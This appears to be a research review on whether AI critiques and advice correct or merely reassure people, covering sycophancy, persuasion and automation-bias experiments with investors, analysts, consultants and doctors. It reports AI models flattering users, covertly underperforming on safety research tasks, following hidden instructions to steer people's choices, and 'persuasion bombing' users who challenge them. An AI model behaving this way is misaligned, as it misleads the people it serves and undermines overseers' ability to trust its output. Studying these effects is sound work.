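An average score is little help in deciding how far to trust a single verdict. A model that is right 97% of the time might make its errors at random, or it might fail every time on one kind of plan. Running the check again will often catch a random error, but it will probably repeat a systematic one, and everyone who uses the same model will miss the same flaw.

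*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. For each group, these models gave the right answer at least once in four attempts, so they could solve the problems but did not do so every time.

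A drop of that size is roughly what chance alone would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Checking a plan may take many more judgements. If it takes 20, each equally reliable, the model would get them all right only 54% of the time. Not every error would matter, but one could mean missing a flaw that ruins the plan.

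The questions in Humanity's First Exam are much simpler than a plan, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. That weakness matters for plans that depend on a chart, a floor plan or a scan, but not for those written as plain text. Reliability can also vary with the subject. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a model may do a weaker job on some tasks without disclosing it.

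### How sycophancy blunts a critic

In TASTE and SIMMER, the model reviews plans that no user has claimed as their own. In practice, people submit their own plans and often make clear that they hope to go ahead. Sycophancy can then weaken the critique itself. The model may leave out a flaw it would otherwise have mentioned, describe it as minor after several paragraphs of praise, or withdraw a correct objection when the user disagrees. A detection rate measured on unclaimed plans may therefore overstate how often models point out flaws in users' own plans.

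Researchers can measure how a user's comments affect a model's verdict by keeping the plan the same and changing only what the user says about it. If the verdict changes consistently over many repeats, the comments must be the cause. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The models gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. Those models are several generations old, so the result can't show how much a current model would change its verdict. But anyone can repeat the test by submitting the same plan several times as their own and several times as a stranger's.

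People sometimes try to avoid flattery by telling the model that a rival wrote the plan or that they suspect it is bad. If the model adjusts to the user's apparent opinion, this may only lead it to report flaws that don't exist instead of missing real ones.

TASTE contains a similar comparison, although it does not involve a user's preference. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave to each being better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to agree less with the experts. Order is irrelevant to quality but can change a model's judgment this much, so a hint about what the user wants could plausibly change it too. The risk is probably greater when a model judges overall quality than when it checks for a specific error, because it can then point to the step that is wrong.

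### Asking in a fresh conversation

People often advise users to have a plan reviewed in a new conversation instead of the one in which they developed it. This is sensible because a new conversation leaves out the user's preferences and the model's approving remarks, which fill the old one after an hour of drafting. The TASTE result offers some indirect support, since models judged better when the research question was hidden from them. But that result rests on 18 pairs, and the hidden information was not a user's opinion. A new conversation also doesn't help if the plan itself shows the user's preference, for example by beginning "I have decided to". If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the preferences and remarks may carry over to the new one.

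Starting a new conversation also has drawbacks. The model loses facts that the user explained earlier, and missing local knowledge led Penda's tool to flag an oxygen reading that was normal at Nairobi's altitude. The model also loses its previous objections. The students who received contradictory feedback were in effect getting a fresh review each time, and Jain and colleagues recommend that such tools give the model the earlier versions of the plan. A reasonable compromise is to start a new conversation and include the facts and constraints, but leave out the user's opinion of the plan and any earlier praise. A direct test would submit plans with known flaws in both new and ongoing conversations, then count how many flaws the model found and how many it invented.

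In *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) recommend two ways to structure a request about a high-stakes plan: a premortem, in which the model assumes that the plan has failed and explains why, and steelmanning, in which it makes the strongest case for an opposing view. They acknowledge that structuring a request in these ways is not evidence that it will work. They are also sceptical of telling a model to "act as an expert", citing a study of 162 such roles in which assigning one did not make answers to factual questions more accurate. Instead, they suggest specifying what the reviewer should examine, such as cash flow or the cost of carrying out the plan. In the kitchen tests, GPT-5.4 avoided far more hidden hazards when it was instructed to check for them, which supports that suggestion.

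## Experiments on whether AI advice corrects people or reassures them

Testing a model by itself can show how often it finds a flaw, but not what people do when it points one out. To learn that, researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without AI advice, then compare the two groups. In most of these experiments, participants can consult a chatbot before answering a question. Few involve a finished plan that someone submits for review, so the experiments are better evidence about AI advice in general than about advisory checks.

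### The average over hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled hundreds of such experiments, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Each result compares people who worked alone with people who used generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

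The experiments measure performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result into a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a small correction for small samples. If people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI would average 65.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people working alone.

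That 0.53 is the pooled result for human and AI together against the human alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61, so on average there is augmentation. Only 171 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Those show no synergy on average, because the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). If the AI alone averaged 70 on the example test, the pair would average 66.5. In 2024 the same team found 0.64 and −0.23 for the same two comparisons with mostly older kinds of AI, so the shortfall did not disappear when generative AI arrived.

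These averages are a poor guide to any particular use. About 93% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and some people did worse with AI than without it. The averages also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so reaching the same decision sooner can count as an improvement. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, possibly because small experiments with disappointing results are harder to publish. When a human and an AI are about equally good, luck helps determine which one counts as better, which makes the test for synergy slightly too strict.

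Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were at the task, which was mostly true of decisions and less so of creative work. They also gained more when the AI explained its answer, and when human and AI handled different parts of the task. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. Because these features overlap and Vaccaro and colleagues tested each one separately, they treat the patterns as leads for new experiments. The finding on explanations is mildly encouraging for advisory checks, since a critique is a kind of explanation.

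### A chatbot that mostly agreed

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way people leaned before they received any advice. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. In one, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double on the way but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they estimated a tax bill, forecast a company's earnings or divided money between savings and a share fund.

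After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The software then randomly assigned each person to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes, and then participants made their final decision.

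The ordinary chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions that made it resemble ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without AI, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It grew by a marginally significant amount in one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

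Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict this result, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The researchers had just been asked about sycophancy in the same survey, which may have made them give it more weight.

A one-sided adviser can still be informative. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and it also supplied facts and calculations. Choices converged more in conversations where it raised more opposing arguments or facts, or mentioned a number close to the right answer. Longer chats were not associated with more convergence, so extra time to think probably does not explain the result. Participants who used AI at least once a week also converged more than the others. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people learn from a flattering adviser while discounting the flattery they expect.

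The more sycophantic chatbot tested the limits of this discounting by devoting 77% of its arguments to the user's side. The convergence almost disappeared, leaving the gap between the two sides about the same as with no AI. Few people will meet that much flattery in ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them favoured the user's side, but none as heavily as the more sycophantic chatbot, and the slant has not grown since 2024.

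On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a modest improvement. People also became more confident in their final choices, both on these tasks and on those that depended on personal preference. But they did not become more certain that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. The chatbot therefore corrected people somewhat and also reassured them about their revised decisions.

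Convergence is not always an improvement. Suppose two café owners expect 400 and 600 customers a day at a new branch, an AI persuades them both that 450 is realistic, and 700 come. The owners now agree, but their average error has grown from 200 to 250. Many of the 30 tasks have no right answer. For example, how much money to send a stranger depends on how generous someone wants to be. If generous and stingy people choose closer amounts after a chat, they may have learned something they had overlooked, or they may have moved away from their own preferences toward an amount the chatbot made seem reasonable.

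### Experiments in which agreeable AI hardened people's views

Other researchers have reported what the surveyed experts feared. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 804 people a description of a quarrel in which most online readers had blamed the narrator. Participants imagined being the narrator and read an AI response that either supported the narrator or agreed with most readers. Another 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

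After discussing their own conflicts with the affirming chatbot, people rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who used the other version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects on people who read about an imaginary quarrel were two to three times as large. The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their possible point of view, and this omission may partly explain why people's views hardened. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people. They also found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to make amends.

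In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were, before random assignment. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. The changes came from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

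The results seem to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, but much of the contradiction comes from the choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot with people who used none, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots. For the imaginary quarrels, the alternative was an AI instructed to be critical, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A gap of one point could mean that the affirming chatbot raised people's belief that they were right, that the other chatbot lowered it, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a group that thought the conflict over alone.

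In both experiments, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their original position. Together, the results suggest that an ordinary chatbot corrects people less than a franker one would, but may still correct them more than no adviser at all. The evidence for the comparison with no adviser comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions. They found no sign that convergence was weaker in tasks with a moral side, but none of their tasks asked people to judge their own past behaviour, which people may defend harder than a choice about a savings account.

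In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people who used an unmodified chatbot rarely found the rule, yet their confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 between their first and third guesses. Among people who saw random examples, confidence fell by 57 points. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from random examples lowering confidence, rather than from the chatbot raising it. This experiment had no group without AI either. The chatbot may have been no worse than working alone, because psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who choose their own examples in this puzzle mostly pick ones that fit their guess.

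Still, an ordinary chatbot made people more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks but apparently taught them little in the puzzle. A likely reason is that in the tasks it could explain how to calculate a tax bill or mention a risk the user had missed, while in the puzzle it could only supply another row of numbers, and it tended to choose one that fitted the user's guess. If so, a model is more likely to correct a plan when it brings in outside facts than when it works only with what the user has written.

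The experiments also produced conflicting evidence on whether people like being flattered. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. People may enjoy the usual amount of agreement without wanting more, or they may want support in a quarrel but information when making a financial decision. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right, because Cheng and colleagues did not test an unusually sycophantic chatbot and Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a critical one.

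### What advice does to confidence

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants grew more confident as their answers improved. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows, in five experiments with 3,132 people, that confidence can also rise when answers get worse. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The AI was almost always wrong, because the researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and a model that answered anyway, so any tendency to follow its advice was a mistake.

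In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The second experiment used prepared wrong answers to rule out technical failures, and people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries now do in many search engines, and the share of questions they declined still dropped from 35% to 1%.

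In the third experiment, people who could use the AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those who could not, yet their average confidence was two and a half times as high. A wrong answer does more harm when it replaces "I don't know" than when it replaces another guess, because people who know that they don't know can still go and find out. In planning, the equivalent is deciding that a plan isn't ready. These experiments suggest that a fluent answer can stop people from considering that option, although participants were looking for an answer, not submitting one for review.

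Small financial stakes made people more careful, but still much less careful than people who had no AI to ask. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues expected these stakes to make people withhold more answers, but with a smaller effect when AI was available. Instead, when reminders of the stakes appeared before every question, the share of withheld answers rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People with money at stake also asked the AI less often and answered correctly more often (16% of the time instead of 11%).

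The size of these effects depends on how bad the advice was. With a reliable model, it would be reasonable for people to answer more questions and to be more confident. Newer models that the researchers tried, such as GPT-5.5, often got the easier questions right. But people were confident in answers from a model that was almost always wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on a check. Their confidence seems to have depended much more on having an answer than on whether the answer was good.

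Advice that contradicts people seems to have the opposite effect. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied 440 people in a money-sharing game, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Each participant chatted briefly with another player, predicted how much that player had given them and rated their own confidence. They then saw an estimate that was presented as an AI's but that the researchers had set above or below their prediction. Confidence fell after people saw the estimate, and it fell most among those who rejected it.

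In an advisory check, an organisation's records would show only that these people overrode the AI, although they had become less sure of their answer and might have been readier to reconsider if another sign of trouble had appeared. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so part of this drop in confidence could have come from answering the same question twice. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the unsure moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of the confident. This gap was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide.

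A model's overconfidence may add to the user's. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts of stock returns were too optimistic and relied too much on recent trends. The models also gave ranges of possible returns that were too narrow, because they underestimated extreme gains. If someone tests a financial plan against such an optimistic forecast, the plan may look safer than it is.

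### Steering investors to the better or the worse fund

Besides being sycophantic, a chatbot can mislead people if the company that provides it prefers one decision over another. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far a chatbot with such a preference can steer people in a choice that has a provably right answer.

Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units at a time, Fund A leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units of each contribution after fees, before any market gains or losses, and Fund B leaves 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing 100, Fund B is better, leaving 91.2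 units against 89.2. The two funds are equal at contributions of about 67 units. Because both grow at the same rate, market returns don't affect which one is better.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. But in the experiment, they told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and did not tell participants about this instruction. In another version, they presented it as the bank's chatbot and said that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the choice. They also tested human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

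| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot corrected many people when it was right and misled many when it was wrong. It was right half the time, and averaged over both cases, about 61% of people chose the better fund, roughly the same share as without advice. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbot's influence but still had less.

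Telling people about the bank's interest made no measurable difference, possibly in part because they did not know which fund would earn the bonus and so could not tell in which direction to discount the advice. Greubel and colleagues found that human and AI advisers made similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. A language model used to rate the transcripts scored the AI's advice as more persuasive, and these ratings accounted for a good part of the AI's advantage. This evidence is tentative because the same model had written the AI's advice.

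The experiment gives rough estimates of two rates that determine whether a check does good. Assuming the advice never drove anyone away from the fund it promoted, it corrected about 65% of the people who would have chosen wrongly and misled about 46% of those who would have chosen correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, people fixed 60% of the flaws that the AI correctly flagged and spoiled only 10% of the sound plans it wrongly flagged. If the rates from the fund experiment applied instead, the check would leave about 87 flawed plans, compared with 70 if nobody used the AI.

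Real checks should usually do less damage than this, because a model that raises a false alarm is not normally instructed to argue for it over several messages. But the results show that a person's final say can do little to protect a sound decision when the reasoning is hard to verify. Participants could see the fees and could have done the sum on a calculator, yet about two thirds chose the worse fund when the chatbot recommended it.

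### What short online tasks leave out

These participants had no plan of their own to defend. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, they selected a leaning shortly after first reading the problem, which is different from spending a month on a proposal and telling colleagues about it. Attachment to a plan could make people resist a correct warning, so convergence might be weaker in practice. Attachment could also give a sycophantic model much more to agree with. Cheng and colleagues came closest to real life by asking people about conflicts they had experienced, but they measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether anyone apologised.

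The tasks also involve little of the knowledge that planners have and a model lacks. The rules of the fund choice and the tax problem each fitted on a screen, and the chatbot had the same information as the participant. Local knowledge often gives people good reasons to reject advice, so an experiment without it may make following the AI look wiser than it would be at work. In AutoAnalysis, however, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so online experiments may understate how much AI helps people who know the subject.

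Participants had little money at stake. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 50 units per period about 3 pence on average. People risking their savings might have checked the fees more carefully, just as people answering the film questions were more cautious when a wrong answer cost them 10 cents. But higher stakes can also bring deadlines and pressure to approve a plan, which leave less time for checking.

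Most participants discussed each problem with the AI only once, but people who use AI at work return to it for months, and their trust in it may change. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no change in the chatbot's effect over ten decisions, but participants made those decisions in about an hour and did not use the same chatbot throughout. Researchers could also score many of the answers immediately because they had designed the problems. A café owner who drops her plan for a second branch after an AI warns against it will never find out how many customers would have come.

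## Trials with professionals who keep the final say

Professionals should be better than online volunteers at resisting bad advice, because they know the subject and its usual mistakes and are responsible for the result. Several research teams have tested this with analysts, consultants and doctors who worked with an AI and were free to reject its proposals.

### Analysts whose AI took sides by coin flip

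Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what a programme or treatment caused. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

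The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

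- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
- The analysts could compare the farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time.
- The estimate could cover all members of the cooperative or only the farms enrolled in the service.
- Every farm could count equally, or farms that produced more could count for more.

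For each of the four choices, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side, but also to stay honest, not alter the data, and switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way.

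Agreement between analyst and agent would prove little without the coin flips, because both might favour the same option for the same good reason. The coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so an analyst who ignored the agent would match it about half the time. Across the four analytical choices, the analysts matched it 86% of the time. On average, about 86% picked a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14% picked it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

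The table shows the four effects the researchers preregistered. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agent's lean had no effect.

| What the agent's lean affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts picked on the four analytical choices | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
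| Which policy they recommended | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

The result on how often analysts switched sides comes closest to an advisory check, because these analysts had a view before the agent argued against it. They switched in 60% of such cases, according to KIberblick. Subtracting the 53-point effect implies that they switched in about 7% of cases when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of the switching. But the 60% figure probably comes from a minority of the decisions, because in 77% of all decisions the agent named its side before the analyst took one, and many analysts may have had no view yet. Those who did have a view had held it for an hour at most.

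Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed every lean were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

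This doesn't show that the agent fooled anyone. Someone convinced by an argument will naturally give it as her reason without saying who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. But a manager reading such a report can't tell how much of the judgement came from the person who signed it, and Turner points out that asking analysts how much they relied on AI won't fully reveal this either.

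### How the small choices settled the large one

The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation. The trial collected only one recommendation from each of 50 people, so it could not measure this effect precisely. The result is consistent with anything from no effect to an effect of more than 30 points. The analysts might have deferred to the agent on technical details but kept control of the final recommendation.

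However, the technical details largely determined that decision. Suppose that farms with the advisory service harvest 5% more per hectare but spend 3% more. If the analyst measures productivity by yield per hectare, the service raises it by 5%, which is above the board's threshold, so she recommends extending the service. If she measures it by yield per unit of cost, the gain is only about 2% (1.05 / 1.03 ≈ 1.019), so she recommends ending the service. An agent that has already persuaded her to use one of these measures therefore doesn't need to argue about the recommendation.

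The trial provides some evidence that this happened. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations using only which way the agent leaned on the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure because the researchers had not planned this analysis, and four facts about each of 50 people can predict an outcome fairly well by luck.

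A human signature at the end therefore gives an organisation limited control over the result. If an AI helped to choose the measure, the comparison and the sample, those choices may have determined the conclusion before anyone signs it. A reviewer who looks only for errors would find none, because each choice was reasonable.

### What following the agent cost the analysts

Both options were defensible, so the analysts did nothing wrong by following the agent, and the trial can't measure over-reliance. If two methods are equally good, it may be sensible to accept the one the agent suggests and spend the time on something else.

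The analysts also seem to have had good reason to value the agent's help. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the trial was designed to measure the effect of the agent's lean, not of having an agent. Still, the agent may have made the analysts' work more competent while taking over most of their discretion.

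The trial has other limitations. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, which weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results. An effect of 72 points would hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, but one of 17 points might not. The trial used only one task and synthetic data, and just under a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in analysis. The participants also knew statistics but not farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have had firm views on whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

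The agent was also unusually one-sided, because it had instructions to argue for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Yet in 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Even without instructions to lean one way, the researchers' agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial used coin flips to spread the leans evenly across the analysts, but in ordinary use everyone with the same agent would get the same lean. If 20 teams then reached the same conclusion, they might take their agreement as confirmation, although it would partly reflect the lean of one model.

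Human analysts also have biases. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' attitudes to immigration had affected their choice of methods, and through it their results. But the paper found that telling two coding agents to hold anti-immigration views barely changed their average estimates, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both. An analyst who follows such an agent may therefore replace a personal bias with one that many other analysts share.

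### Consultants who challenged the model

Few of the analysts asked for the case against the agent's view. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, suggests that asking for it may not be a good remedy if the model itself answers the challenge. The researchers studied 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a language model to work on a business problem.

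The researchers identified 132 occasions on which a consultant tried to validate the model's output. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* describes the consultants checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing outright. The researchers then examined the use of persuasion in the model's replies and found appeals to credibility, logic and emotion (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*).

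The model typically argued harder for its original answer instead of reconsidering it. It also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". If the café owner asked whether 450 customers a day was realistic, the reply might include praise for her careful question, a table of figures from other cafés and the conclusion that 450 was well supported. She would have no better reason to believe the number unless she checked where the table came from.

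Skills4Good AI states that the model escalated in all 132 cases, but a reply can contain more arguments and still be right. When a consultant challenges a correct figure, a good adviser should defend it, and explaining the calculation is an appeal to logic. Counting appeals therefore can't establish that the model misled anyone. That would require sorting the challenges by whether the consultant was right, then comparing how often consultants dropped their objections in each group.

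Consultants get worse results when they rely on a model for a problem it can't solve. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants from the same firm a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. A current model might solve that problem easily, but there will be other problems it can't solve.

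A model could behave as it did with the consultants and also be sycophantic, withdrawing correct objections when a user disagrees, although the two seem to conflict. It might give in on a simple fact but defend a long analysis, or apologise for an error and then repeat the same recommendation. In both cases, the user cannot reliably tell from the model's reply whether a challenge was sound.

The study shows a weakness in one kind of oversight, in which a person questions the model and relies on its answers. A consultant who recalculates a figure from the client's spreadsheet doesn't depend on how persuasively the model defends it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went well beyond this finding when she told the business school MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

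### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some researchers deliberately add errors to an AI's output so that they know when it is wrong and can measure the harm. In an influential early example, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

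Seeing predictions from an ordinary AI model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the biased model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, although the highlighted features were irrelevant to the diagnosis and could have exposed the bias. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

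These results give a rough idea of how much error a clinic could tolerate. Suppose that a share q of the predictions come from the biased model, the rest come from the ordinary one, and clinicians respond to each as they did in the experiment. The gains and losses cancel out when:

2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

This gives a q of about 0.20, so the clinicians would do better without AI if more than a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model. With explanations, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the limit rises to about a third. A model that is usually good can therefore help overall even if doctors seldom notice its mistakes. But the overall gain would do little for patients in a group on which the model consistently failed, such as those over 80.

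Unlike the clinicians in that experiment, the doctors in a later trial by Qazi and colleagues had been prepared to work with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each diagnosed six written cases. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's public registration.

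Half the physicians received AI recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and could accept, change or reject its suggestions. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. For the diagnosis each physician ranked most likely, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

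The average understates the effect of the AI's wrong advice, because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians scored 84.9% on the three sound cases, they must have scored about 62% on the other three to average 73.3%, so wrong advice would have lowered their scores on those cases by about 23 points. The true figure could differ if finding an error in one case made physicians more suspicious of the advice in the next.

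Both groups had access to AI, so the trial shows how much errors hurt performance compared with flawless advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better alone. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than anything a hospital should use. It isn't clear which way this skews the result. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, while they have little reason to check each answer from an AI that errs once in 50 cases. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a physician to spot.

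The physicians in this trial also received a recommendation rather than a critique of a diagnosis they had already written down. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis might reject a wrong warning about it, but Penda's clinicians often accepted harmful suggestions even though they already had their own notes when they asked for advice.

### Whether expertise, training or the final say protects people

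IT之家 reports that none of the factors of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Still, experts in general are unlikely to be immune to the agent's influence, since all the participants had relevant skills and together they followed the agent 86% of the time.

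Older research suggests that software help may sometimes hurt experts more than novices. In a study described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. Part of this drop may be due to chance, because people who do best in one session usually do slightly worse in the next.

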